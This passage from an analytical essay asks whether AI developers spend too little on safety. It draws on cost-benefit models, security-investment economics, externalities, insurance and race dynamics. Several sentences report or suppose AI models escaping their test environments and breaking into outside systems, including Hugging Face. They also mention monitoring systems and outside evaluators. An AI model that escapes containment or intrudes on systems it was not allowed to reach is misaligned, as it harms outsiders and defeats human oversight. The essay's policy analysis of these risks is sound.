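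These figures are less useful so far for showing a trend. Anthropic plans to publish its measures regularly, according to Soni, and a second compute snapshot under the same rules would allow a comparison. The choice of week could easily explain a rise in the safety share from 6% to 7%. It would be much less likely to explain a rise to 15%, though a cut in capability research still could. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if companies agree to slow the development of frontier AI. Publishing the amount of safety compute as well as its share would let readers see whether safety work had grown or other work had shrunk.

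Regular figures could also be used to check promises. If a company promised to keep safety above 6% of its research compute, a series of snapshots would show whether it had done so, provided that the definition of safety stayed the same. Without outside evaluators, the company would be checking its own compliance. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and monitor measures like these. An evaluator who could see the underlying records could check both the arithmetic and what the company had counted as safety.

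Readers can't use these figures to rank the companies, because Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, OpenAI's 20% is an addition to the cost of certain work, and the staff count covers four companies together. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standard methods for such measurements. Westover and Sheffield want a standard definition of capability work that reasonable experts would apply in the same way, even when they disagree about how useful a project is. They point out that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capability work. Experts could apply it consistently, but it would put every company's safety share at zero.

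A standard definition that left room for safety work would make the shares comparable, but a higher share still wouldn't necessarily mean a safer company. OpenAI introduced its monitoring system after models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI also couldn't rule out that an unreleased model had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety rules. A company in that position has more to monitor than one whose models are weaker or better contained, so it could spend twice the share of its compute on monitoring and still run a greater risk.

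## Why a spending gap does not settle the question

Suppose every developer published audited figures for its spending on safety and on capability research, using definitions that everyone accepted. Readers would know the size of the gap, but they would still need a further argument to conclude that safety receives too little money.

### The missing premise

The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

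1. Developers spend far less on safety than on capability research.
2. AI could do very great harm.
3. Therefore developers spend too little on safety.

Anthropic's compute figures support the first premise, and capability research would probably still be well ahead even with a generous count of safety work. The second premise is more controversial, though many researchers in the survey Alexander cites take it seriously.

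Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because neither premise is about what more safety spending would achieve. Someone with an untreatable disease faces a large risk and may spend very little on medicine, but he has no reason to buy more of a drug that doesn't work.

An argument for more safety spending based on the spending gap must also assume that the next dollar would do more good in safety than in its best other use. But that assumption justifies at least a small increase by itself, whatever the size of the gap. If the next dollar spent on safety would prevent five dollars' worth of harm, and would do less good anywhere else, safety should get that dollar whether capability research receives twenty times as much as safety or half as much.

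### Three laboratories with the same accounts

Three hypothetical AI laboratories, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each spend $1 billion a year on safety and $20 billion on capability research, so a comparison of their accounts would show the same twenty-to-one gap at all three.

A laboratory's *expected loss* is the harm it might cause to everyone, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Call the expected loss H if the laboratory spends nothing on safety. If it spends s, the expected loss falls to

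H × e^(−s/k)

where e is about 2.718 and k sets how fast returns diminish. When k is $0.5 billion, every extra $350 million or so of safety work halves whatever loss remains. When k is $25 billion, halving the loss takes about $17 billion.

From this formula we can work out that the next dollar avoids (H/k) × e^(−s/k) dollars of loss, which is simply the remaining expected loss divided by k. Suppose that a dollar in its best other use is worth exactly one dollar. The laboratory should then keep adding safety work until the next dollar avoids only one dollar of loss. That happens when

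s = k × ln(H/k)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If H is no larger than k, even the first dollar avoids at most a dollar of loss, and the best budget is zero.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability spending | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Safety spending | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected loss without safety spending (H) | $20 billion | $2 billion | $20 billion |
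| Rate at which returns diminish (k) | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $25 billion |
| Expected loss that remains | $2.71 billion | $0.27 billion | $19.2 billion |
| Loss avoided by the next dollar | $5.41 | $0.54 | $0.77 |
| Best safety budget | $1.84 billion | $0.69 billion | zero |

Alder spends much too little. Another $0.84 billion would cut its remaining expected loss from $2.71 billion to $0.5 billion, for a net gain of about $1.36 billion.

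Birch spends slightly too much on safety, although its programme as a whole is worth the money. The programme costs $1 billion and avoids $1.73 billion of loss, but the last $0.31 billion of spending avoids only about $0.23 billion of that loss.

Cedar has by far the largest remaining expected loss, yet its optimal spending under the formula is zero, because its $1 billion avoids only $0.78 billion of loss. A critic could still be right that Cedar is reckless, but more of its current safety work would be a poor response to the danger. Cedar might do better to delay its next model or look for different methods. A discovery that lowered its k from $25 billion to $0.5 billion would be worth up to $17.7 billion, so research aimed at such a discovery could be an excellent investment.

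The calculation did not use the $20 billion of capability spending. It arguably should have, because capability research makes models more dangerous and so raises H. But even with that effect included, the best safety budget need not be a constant share of capability spending. If Alder doubled its capability spending to $40 billion and this doubled H, its best safety budget would rise only from $1.84 billion to $2.19 billion, falling from 9.2% of capability spending to 5.5%.

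All the numbers in this example are invented. Nobody has published a reliable H or k for a real developer, and estimating them is much harder than reading accounts. Only Alder's critics are right here, but without estimates of both H and k, Cedar's critics would make the same argument from the same figures.

### The 37% rule in information security

Economists have studied a similar problem in information security, where losses are easier to price. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modelled a firm that wants to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. Without new spending, an attack would succeed with probability v. The loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks, is L, so the expected loss is vL. If the firm spends z on security, an attack succeeds with the lower probability S(z, v), and the net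 benefit is

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The firm should spend until one more dollar lowers the expected loss by exactly one dollar, just as the three laboratories should.

Gordon and Loeb open their paper with an inference much like the argument from the gap. They cite a survey in which 91% of respondents had detected security breaches within a year and the organisations that estimated their losses had lost over $2 million on average, and they infer that many firms appear to spend too little. The losses alone can't establish that. In Gordon and Loeb's own model, no finite budget makes vulnerable information perfectly safe, so a firm with exactly the right budget would still suffer some breaches. They conclude that what matters is "the reduction in expected loss with the investment".

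They give an example in which L is $400,000 and very vulnerable information is especially expensive to protect. The best budget is zero when an attack would succeed less than about 10% of the time, because the information is already fairly safe. It is also zero above about 70%, because money makes too little difference. They compare this second case, which is also Cedar's position, with news that a firm is trying to sell one of its businesses. That news can leak from so many people that watching all of them would cost more than it was worth.

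Highly effective spending can also justify a smaller budget. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, describes an invented appliance maker with several databases worth $100 million each. One has a 20% chance of a breach, for an expected loss of $20 million, and another has an 80% chance, for an expected loss of $80 million. The guide assigns $4 million to the first database. The second gets only $3 million under the guide's formulas, because that amount cuts its expected loss to $1.25 million and a fourth million could prevent little further loss.

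The paper's best-known result is an upper limit on the optimal budget. Gordon and Loeb considered two families of curves for how spending reduces the chance of a breach, S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1), where α and β measure how productive the spending is. For both, the optimal budget never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%, and it is often much lower. When β is 1 in the first family, for instance, it never exceeds 25%.

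The same cap applies to the curve in the three-laboratory example. Birch spends $1 billion, or 50% of its H of $2 billion, so anyone who knew H and trusted the curve could tell without knowing k that Birch overspends. Alder and Cedar each spend 5% of H, far below the cap, yet Alder should spend more and Cedar should spend nothing. The cap can therefore reveal some over-investment, but a budget below it may be too small, too large or just right.

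The cap also does not hold for every curve that meets Gordon and Loeb's basic assumptions. They had left that question open, and Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed curves within their framework for which the best budget comes arbitrarily close to 50% of the expected loss. If one technical condition on the smoothness of the curve is dropped, the best budget can come arbitrarily close to 100%. Kjell Hausken had already found counterexamples, but Willemson notes that they depart further from the original assumptions.

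Suppose ten separate faults each add $10 million to a developer's expected loss, and each costs $9 million to fix. Fixing all ten is worthwhile, even though it costs 90% of the expected loss. Each repair removes a larger share of the remaining risk than the one before, from a tenth for the first to all of it for the last. Such cases cannot arise if the logarithm of the breach probability is a convex function of spending, a condition given in *SECAdvisor* (2023), which describes a planning tool for security budgets. Under that condition, each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

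*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the cap to the cost of controlling AI agents and says a programme that spends more is "over-insuring". That could be right for an office assistant whose worst mistake is an expensive refund. But the claim needs evidence that risk falls with spending on the controls in the way the cap assumes, and the fault-fixing example suggests that for some controls it may not. The book also notes that an organisation must be able to reconstruct what its agents did before it can estimate the expected harm, so a company with poor records might be unable to calculate the 37% cap.

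Gordon and Loeb would not apply the cap to an AI catastrophe. They exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets because they assume a firm that cares only about average outcomes, and few people judge a small chance of ruin that way. They expect a more cautious decision-maker to spend more. An intelligent opponent can also raise the right amount to spend. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who also chooses how much to invest, and finds that a defender may do best to spend up to the whole potential loss. This finding applies more directly to misuse of AI than to accidents, because someone trying to get a weapon design out of a chatbot can respond to each new safeguard.

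### Defence in proportion to deployment

A different model does produce a best ratio of protection to AI use. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, considers a firm that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defending it against attackers. The probability of a breach is deployment divided by the sum of deployment and defence. The damage from a breach rises with deployment, with the AI's capability, and with a loss factor that is higher when the firm does a poor job of limiting what an intruder could reach. For a given amount of deployment, the best ratio is

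defence ÷ deployment = √(loss factor × capability) − 1

or zero if the loss factor multiplied by capability is 1 or less.

One unit of defence for every twenty units of deployment would be the right ratio if that product were about 1.1. If the product were 4, a firm with that ratio would need twenty times as much defence, and if the product were 1, the firm should have none. So even in a model where a best ratio exists, no one can calculate it without knowing how bad a breach would be.

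Choi treats deployment and defence as abstract intensities, not dollar amounts, so putting a developer's capability and safety budgets into the formula would be a mistake. The model also covers a firm's own cyber risk and leaves out safety research. It still illustrates what a justified ratio would have to depend on.

The firm can also respond to danger by using less AI, which changes the ratio even if defence spending stays the same. Take a firm with a loss factor of 2 and a score of 3 for how ready its staff and processes are to use AI. If its AI's capability rises from 0.5 to 2, Choi's equations imply that the firm should cut deployment from 2.5 units to 2 and raise defence from zero to 2. It should deploy less because, with such weak controls, the extra damage from a breach outweighs the extra productivity.

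Suppose the same firm had better access controls, which lowered its loss factor from 2 to 0.5. With capability still at 2, it should deploy 4 units and spend nothing on this kind of defence. Its gap between deployment and defence would be much wider than it was with weaker controls, but its expected loss from breaches would be the same. Choi says firms build up such controls through years of investment, so they might barely show up in this year's accounts.

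Choi's formula also assumes that the number of ways an attacker can get in grows in proportion to deployment. If it grows faster, the best ratio also depends on how much AI the firm uses, so a small user and a large one would need different ratios even if they faced the same loss factor and had equally capable AI.

### Waste and shortage in the same total

So far we have assumed that each budget pays for a single kind of safety work. Real budgets pay for many kinds, and some of these can have too little money while others have too much.

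A fourth invented laboratory spends $0.9 billion on screening its chatbot's answers and $0.1 billion on protecting its models from theft. Each programme deals with a separate risk, with an H of $2 billion and a k of $0.25 billion. The next dollar for screening would avoid 22 cents of expected loss, while the next dollar for security would avoid $5.36. The best budget is $0.52 billion for each programme, or $1.04 billion in total, so the laboratory's total of $1 billion is about right. But it could cut its expected loss from $1.40 billion to $0.54 billion by dividing the same $1 billion evenly between the two programmes.

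Public health offers evidence of this pattern. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion for each year of life saved. The overall median was $42,000 per year of life saved, but the median was $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

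Tengs and John Graham, who led Harvard's Center for Risk Analysis, then asked what would happen if the country spent the money differently. Tengs summarised the results in a 1997 report for the National Center for Policy Analysis (NCPA), a US think tank. The 185 measures for which they had national figures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same amount on the most cost-effective measures would have saved about 1.23 million years of life.

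In her examples, screening Black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, but a fifth of them went unscreened. Controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved. Moving $45,000 a year from emission controls to screening would have covered the remaining newborns and saved 192 years of life annually.

By Tengs's figures, the total was probably a little too large as well. If the country had spent all $21.4 billion in the best way, the last measure it paid for would have cost about $600,000 per year of life saved. Tengs estimates that people are willing to pay a few hundred thousand dollars for a year of life, which implies a somewhat smaller total. The country could have been spending slightly too much overall and far too little on its best programmes. Looking only at the total, or comparing it with GDP, would not have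 revealed either problem.

The law professor Lisa Heinzerling disputes much of this in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002). She found that 90 of the 185 measures were environmental and that the Environmental Protection Agency had implemented only 11 of these. Tengs had testified that the study treated only 20 of the 185 measures as completely unused. The study therefore counted at least 59 environmental measures as partly in use although no agency had ever required them, and if nobody was paying for them, there was no money to move elsewhere.

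Tengs replied that the experts she consulted said companies might have adopted some of the measures anyway. Heinzerling finds this implausible for controls that cost so much and mostly benefit other people, and she is probably right about the most expensive ones. She also found that the study listed some measures more than once, and the phosphorus plants five times. The study also counted only years of life, so it left out the nonfatal illnesses that emission controls prevent and the wildlife they protect.

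These criticisms seriously weaken the claim that reallocation would have doubled the benefit, but they weaken the evidence of shortage less. Doubts about the phosphorus plants don't change the fact that sickle cell screening was cheap and effective, and that a fifth of the newborns who needed it didn't get it. Omitting benefits could also mislead an AI developer. If someone judged a security team only by how many thefts it prevented, part of its budget could look wasteful even though the team also kept the company's own AI agents from escaping their test environments.

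### When a small budget suggests a high return

Someone who argues from the gap can reply that the missing premise is often easy to supply. People tend to do the most useful work first, so each extra dollar does less good than the one before. A very small budget has paid for only the first few projects, and the next ones should be nearly as good. People who compare charitable causes call this the argument from *neglectedness*. Other things being equal, an extra dollar does more good when spent on a problem that few people are working on.

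This is a good argument, and the three-laboratory formula supports part of it. If Alder spent $0.1 billion on safety instead of $1 billion, its next dollar would prevent about $33 of loss instead of $5.41. For a given laboratory facing a given risk, a smaller budget always has a higher marginal benefit.

But this compares Alder with a poorer version of itself, so it doesn't show that a small budget has a high marginal benefit in absolute terms. Even if Cedar spent nothing on safety, its next dollar would avoid only 80 cents of loss. The argument also holds only if the budget is small compared with the amount of useful work available. Capability spending is a poor guide to that amount, because a laboratory could have twenty times as many good capability projects as good safety projects, or the reverse.

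The assumption that people do the best work first can also be wrong. *Investing in Cybersecurity* justifies diminishing returns on the grounds that rational decision-makers generally choose the most valuable investments first. Tengs found no relationship between how cost-effective the health measures were and whether anyone had implemented them. If safety managers choose projects just as haphazardly, the size of a budget would be weak evidence of under- or over-investment. A small budget may already include some poor projects, and the next dollar may go to another, while a large budget may leave out a cheap and excellent one.

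The reply is strongest where the work has already proved useful and more of it could clearly be done. Suppose a developer has a test that reliably finds dangerous behaviour, and enough staff and chips to run it on every model, but funds it for only one in ten. Unless the other models are much less risky, the small testing budget is good evidence that testing another model would be worthwhile. Even here, that conclusion rests on what the test has found and which models haven't been tested, and the ratio of spending on testing to spending on capability research adds little.

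When safety work has fixed costs, a small budget may not mean that extra spending would bring a high return. Suppose Alder had to spend $3 billion on a secure data centre before any of its other safety work had an effect. Its present $1 billion would achieve nothing, and neither would the next dollar. Yet a budget of $4.84 billion would cut its expected loss from $20 billion to $0.5 billion, a saving of $19.5 billion. Alder would therefore be spending far too little, even though the marginal benefit of its spending was zero. If the data centre cost $18 billion, though, the programme would cost more than it saved, and the best budget would be zero.

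Gordon and Loeb avoid this problem by assuming that the firm already has some security, so extra spending can help at once. This may be reasonable for a large developer adding to an established safety team, but it's less reasonable for a new government institute that has to hire staff and get access to models before it can test anything.

Another difficulty is a shortage of able researchers. If only a few hundred people can do a certain kind of work, and they are already doing it, more money may mostly raise their pay. Suppose only ten cents of each extra dollar at Alder pays for additional work. The next dollar would then avoid about 54 cents of loss instead of $5.41. The other ninety cents would go to the researchers, so society wouldn't lose that money, but it wouldn't make anyone safer. A donor trying to reduce risk would have reason to fund something else.

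The shortage of skilled people should ease over time, because higher pay attracts people and money can train them. An extra billion dollars could therefore achieve much more if spread over five years than if spent within a few months. This makes neglectedness a stronger argument for steady growth in spending than for an immediate jump.

Some safety work also does little to reduce the risk. A developer could pay for careful safeguards on a dangerous capability that anyone can get from a competitor's unprotected model, or publish long reports that change no decision about what it releases. Such work may get very little money because people who understand it expect little from it, so their lack of interest does not prove that they overlooked an opportunity. Their judgement cannot be trusted completely, though, because a developer's managers may ignore useful work whose benefits go mainly to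 other people.

This uncertainty can still favour spending more. Suppose a regulator can't tell whether a laboratory resembles Alder or Cedar. An extra dollar would avoid $5.41 of loss in Alder's case and 77 cents in Cedar's, so a chance of just over 5% that the laboratory resembles Alder would be enough to justify slightly more spending. At even odds, the best budget would be about $1.73 billion, almost as much as if the regulator were certain that the laboratory resembled Alder. A sceptic therefore can't show that more spending would be a mistake just by saying that nobody knows whether safety work is effective. He would need reasons to think that laboratories like Alder are very rare, or that even the best safety work avoids much less than $5 of harm for each extra dollar.

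## Why a developer's best budget can differ from society's

Even if Alder's managers knew exactly how much harm their laboratory might do and how well safety work would reduce it, they might not spend the $1.84 billion that was best in the example, because that figure counts everyone's losses. If the company would bear only a tenth of those losses itself, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own systems, its expected loss would be $2 billion instead of $20 billion, and the best budget for the company would be $0.69 billion. Alder's actual budget of $1 billion would then be too large for its shareholders but too small for society, since the next dollar would prevent 54 cents of the company's losses and $5.41 of losses overall.

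The one-tenth figure is invented, but there are several reasons to expect a developer to bear only part of the harm it causes, or to gain only part of the benefit of its safety work.

### Harm to outsiders

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who have no say in the decision that causes it. When a model harms outsiders, the developer underestimates the marginal benefit of safety work, while the marginal cost stays the same.

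A developer's best budget should be closer to society's when the victims of accidents are its customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* distinguishes accidents that hurt customers, such as a chatbot giving a user bad advice, from accidents that hurt third parties, such as a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. Customers who think a product is dangerous will pay less for it or buy another, so the seller loses money even if nobody sues. A stranger whose bank account the escaped model empties can't put that pressure on the developer, so he has to rely on the courts, and he may never learn whose model did it.

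A developer's accounts show settlements and money set aside for lawsuits, but not harm that nobody has claimed compensation for. A company with no legal costs might have a harmless model, or it might have victims who can't tell which company was responsible.

### Findings that rivals can use

Safety research can also help companies that didn't pay for it. For example, a better way to detect deception in a model might cost $10 million to develop and save each of four developers $4 million. No developer would gain by paying for it alone, but the four together would gain $6 million. The developer's marginal benefit is lower than society's because it leaves out what rivals would save. If one company funded the work anyway, its research budget would include the $10 million, but its accounts would not show that three others had used the result.

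Four companies could share the cost of a discovery, but each would rather let the other three pay. More competition can make the problem worse, because when more companies divide a market, each has fewer sales over which to spread the fixed cost.

Headlights that don't dazzle oncoming drivers are a similar case, because they mostly help people in other cars and a manufacturer can't easily charge for that. Insurers have more to gain, since they pay for crashes whoever made the cars. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash, but that insurers rarely cooperate like this.

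### Private and social returns to ordinary research

Economists have measured a gap of this kind for research in general. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, started from the fact that one company's research can help other firms by giving them ideas and hurt them by taking their customers. A study of only the total effect would not separate the two.

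To separate the two effects, the economists used firms' patents to measure how similar their technologies were, and the industries they sold in to measure how similar their products were. Some pairs of firms had similar technology but sold quite different products. In data on several hundred US companies from 1981 to 2001, a company's patents, productivity and stock market value tended to rise when firms with similar technology did more research, but its market value tended to fall when firms with similar products did.

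A scientific breakthrough might have made a whole group of firms spend more on research and do better at the same time, which would look like a spillover. The economists therefore also used changes in federal and state tax credits, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others. They estimated that an extra $100 spent on research returned roughly $21 a year to the firm that spent it and $55 a year to the economy as a whole.

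The study is good evidence that companies under-invest in research generally, and safety research may well have a similar gap. But its estimates don't apply directly to safety research. The study measured returns through output, and preventing a disaster doesn't add to any company's sales, so the gap for safety could be much larger. It could also be smaller for work that applies only to one company's models.

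The estimate also covers research of all kinds, so it would support more capability research as much as more safety research, even though frontier capability research may add danger that the study's returns don't include. The method would also be hard to repeat with frontier developers, because there are only a few of them and they use similar technology to sell similar products.

### Losses larger than the company

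Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* if it couldn't pay for all the harm it might do. Take a developer that is worth $100 billion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, but the owners can't lose more than the company, so their own expected loss is only $100 million. A project that cost $200 million and halved the chance would save society $500 million and the owners $50 million. The owners would turn it down even if every victim sued and the courts worked perfectly.

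Limited assets therefore lower owners' marginal benefit from safety spending, but only for disasters big enough to bankrupt the company. The company's accounts show roughly how much it could pay, but not how large a disaster it might cause.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* judged in 2025 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a claim of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. It judged that the smaller startups probably couldn't, although Anthropic might be able to raise the money. By June 2026, Anthropic's cash and short-term investments could cover such a claim several times over, but they would still fall far short of covering a trillion-dollar disaster.

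There is an argument that having few assets can make a company more careful. If a disaster would take everything the company has, the money it spends on precautions would partly have gone to victims anyway, so precautions cost the owners less. But this effect is small when a disaster is very unlikely. The article reports that studies of environmental damage, including one of oil and gas drilling, found strong evidence that firms take less care when bankruptcy limits what they can lose.

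Insurance could turn part of a possible future loss into a current expense for the developer. Suppose an insurer agreed to cover up to $20 billion and put the chance of a disaster at one in a thousand. A fair premium would be $20 million a year, and safety work that halved the chance would cut it by $10 million. The premium would be one of the few budget lines to include an outsider's estimate of the danger. But in the trillion-dollar example, it would reflect only a fiftieth of the expected loss.

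A judgment-proof company has little reason to insure against losses it would never pay, so the article recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic accidents. It prefers a single specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally one they own jointly. Such an insurer would gain from a safety finding whichever client used it, so it might fund research that no client would fund alone.

Insurance can also make companies careless, since the insurer pays for the damage. The plan works only if the insurer can see what precautions a developer takes and adjust the premium accordingly, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months. Cristian Trout, who wrote the article, works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so readers may want to be a little wary of his recommendation. His explanation of why the largest losses don't reach a company's owners doesn't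 depend on that recommendation.

### Racing

Racing mostly affects the marginal cost of safety work. A developer that spends another month on testing may lose customers, or the chance to be first with a much more capable system. Its rivals gain much of what it loses, so the month costs the developer more than it costs society. (The public may also lose by waiting longer for a useful model, and that is a real cost.)

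*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

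When enough firms compete, they race to build AGI even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. For example, five equally matched firms might face a 50% chance that AGI causes a catastrophe costing each of them $100 billion. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets $60 billion. A firm that races loses $44 billion on average. If it drops out but the other four continue and the risk stays the same, it loses $50 billion on average. So it stays in, although all five would be better off if nobody built AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that a greater risk of catastrophe does not stop the race, even when the catastrophe would hit every racer equally.

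A low safety budget could mean that a firm is racing or just that it has few useful safety projects. A higher total budget is also ambiguous. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on how many firms there are. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that when there are few competitors, firms put some of the extra resources into safety, which can improve it.

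The amount spent on safety may also matter less than the speed of development, which the safety share alone doesn't show. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three developers in a period that starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common limit on capability research, set to serve the three developers' joint interests, lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 4.1%. Requiring each developer instead to devote a quarter of its compute to safety, five times the share Gan assumes, cuts the chance only to 53.6%.

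These numbers describe a scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of the competition so that developers race at the assumed speed. The model therefore helps explain what could make developers race that hard, but it isn't evidence that they do. The common limit also isn't a social optimum, because it leaves out consumers and everyone else with something to lose.

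Sources disagree somewhat about what one cautious company can achieve. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that convincingly commits to going slower should lead its competitors to slow down as well. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to every company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well these work in the long run is limited.

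In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-seeking firms can both pause instead of racing when neither is ahead and their capabilities are not too far beyond what society can handle safely. But they may still race even if safety progresses almost as fast as capabilities can, so better safety research won't necessarily stop them.

People behave somewhat like this in a simplified race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who fell behind turned to unsafe development, and its estimates suggest they also tended to copy the other player's previous choice. Managers with billions of dollars and their reputations at stake might act differently.

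### When competition raises safety spending

Competition can also push safety spending up. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot built on another company's language model. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency bears the cost. The model has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its language model.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the price of access.
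3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and prices adjust to demand.

An agency's cost per sale is

a + b/N^β

where N is the amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of having too little training, and β sets how quickly more data reduces it. The provider's data counts towards N at a discount, because it is less relevant to each agency's business. If the provider hasn't already done enough, the agency adds data until one more item costs as much as it saves:

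N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here λ is the cost of an item, and A is how much the agency's profit falls when its cost per sale rises. To find the best level for total industry profit or for welfare, we replace A with the effect of that rise on industry profit or on welfare.

The answers depend on how many agencies there are and how similar their products are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table uses Tsoy's formulas with β equal to 1 and sets the level that is best for industry profit at 100 in each row.

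| Agencies | Similarity of products | Best for industry profit | Market level | Best for welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 100 | 115 | 132 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 100 | 153 | 158 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 100 | 191 | 176 |

In every row, the market level is above the level that is best for the industry, because an agency that lowers its costs takes customers from the others and doesn't take their loss into account. The level that is best for welfare is also above the industry's best, because customers gain from lower prices. With five agencies selling very similar products, the market level is higher than the welfare level too.

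Welfare in the main version of the model is the agencies' and provider's profits plus what customers gain from buying. It leaves out the harm that accidents do to those customers. Counting that harm could put the best level above 191, so the last row doesn't show that the agencies make their chatbots too safe.

Competition can also lower the amount of safety training. With more rivals, each agency sells less and so gains less from lowering its cost per sale. But if there are enough agencies, the provider may do all the training itself, because its work helps every agency and it can charge them all for it.

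The provider gains from safety only through higher fees, and bargaining leaves it with part of the benefit. Suppose it charges a subscription and keeps half the gain, and the value of its data to an agency grows with the square root of the amount. It will then collect only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. As long as the agencies add training of their own, they make up the difference and the chatbots are just as safe. But each agency pays to repeat work that the provider could have done once. Someone who looked only at the provider's safety budget might wrongly conclude from the shortfall that the finished products were unsafe.

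Tsoy also works out what regulators could do:

- A minimum safety standard for finished products changes nothing if they already meet it, and otherwise makes them safer.
- Audits that make the provider do more lead the agencies to do less, but total safety never falls. If the agencies still do some training, a moderate requirement raises both industry profit and welfare.
- Higher fines for accidents increase safety investment and reduce profits.
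- A subsidy to the agencies makes products safer if they are already adding training. If they add none, the subsidy has to go to the provider.

Rules that are too strict could make agencies give up the chatbot, or could drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies avoid this but need public money.

All this assumes identical agencies, a single provider, perfect enforcement and an AI model that doesn't let one agency drive out the rest. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks. The results may be a fair guide to ordinary chatbot mistakes, but they are little help in deciding whether Alder should spend more to prevent a disaster.

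### Spending more than is best for society

Frontier developers may repeat one another's work just as the travel agencies do. If four developers each spend $5 million on similar tests of whether a model could help someone make a virus, and a shared test would cost $8 million, they waste $12 million. An auditor would have to compare the projects to find this waste, because the four budgets wouldn't reveal it. Some repetition is useful, because a second team may find a mistake that made a dangerous model look safe. Even clear waste wouldn't justify spending less in total if another safety project were worth the $12 million.

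A developer may also spend on safety to improve its reputation, which can benefit the public. Research cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that concern for reputation can bring care closer to the best level when customers can't judge safety for themselves, although this effect weakens as competition increases.

Whether a safety project is worth its cost to society depends on how much harm it prevents. Suppose a $50 million project wins a developer $80 million of profit from rivals and prevents $10 million of harm. The developer gains $30 million, but society loses $40 million because the profit is only transferred between companies. If the project prevented $60 million of harm, it would be worthwhile for both. Reputation can also lead to too little spending, because an accident at one developer could damage public trust in all of them, and each has an incentive to let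 the others pay to prevent accidents.

Fear of bankruptcy can lead a company to take more or less care than is best for society. It may take too much if lawsuits are the main threat, because its owners would also lose their future profits, and too little if the main threat is weak sales. Anthropic's warning to investors that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors is a sign that frontier developers face the second danger.

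Some firms may be too cautious because they are waiting to learn from rivals' early mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that a firm may delay entering a market for this reason, but also that the advantage of moving first can lead firms to release AI too early. We would need to know which incentive is stronger. A late release could reflect either good judgement or free-riding, and we couldn't tell which from the firm's accounts.

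Finally, a company may count ordinary product improvements as safety work. Firms in China did something similar when the government cut taxes for those whose research spending passed a threshold. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and colleagues (2021) estimated that about a quarter of the research spending these firms reported was relabeled from other expenses. AI developers might be tempted to do the same if the public or a regulator rewarded them for reporting high safety spending.

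Relabelling product work as safety work inflates a developer's reported safety spending, but doesn't mean the developer spends too much on safety. If a developer reports $1 billion of safety spending, and $400 million of that is product work it would do even if its models were harmless, it actually spends $600 million on safety.

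## What extra safety work displaces

If a developer spends $600 million on genuine safety work, its accounts record what it paid for chips and staff, but not the opportunity cost of using them for safety.

A safety experiment that uses $1 million of rented chips would appear in the accounts as $1 million, but its cost to society depends on how the chips would otherwise have been used. If they would have sat idle, the experiment cost society almost nothing. If they would have served customers willing to pay $3 million, it cost about $3 million. If they would have helped train a more dangerous model, the cost could be negative, because the public might be better off without that training.

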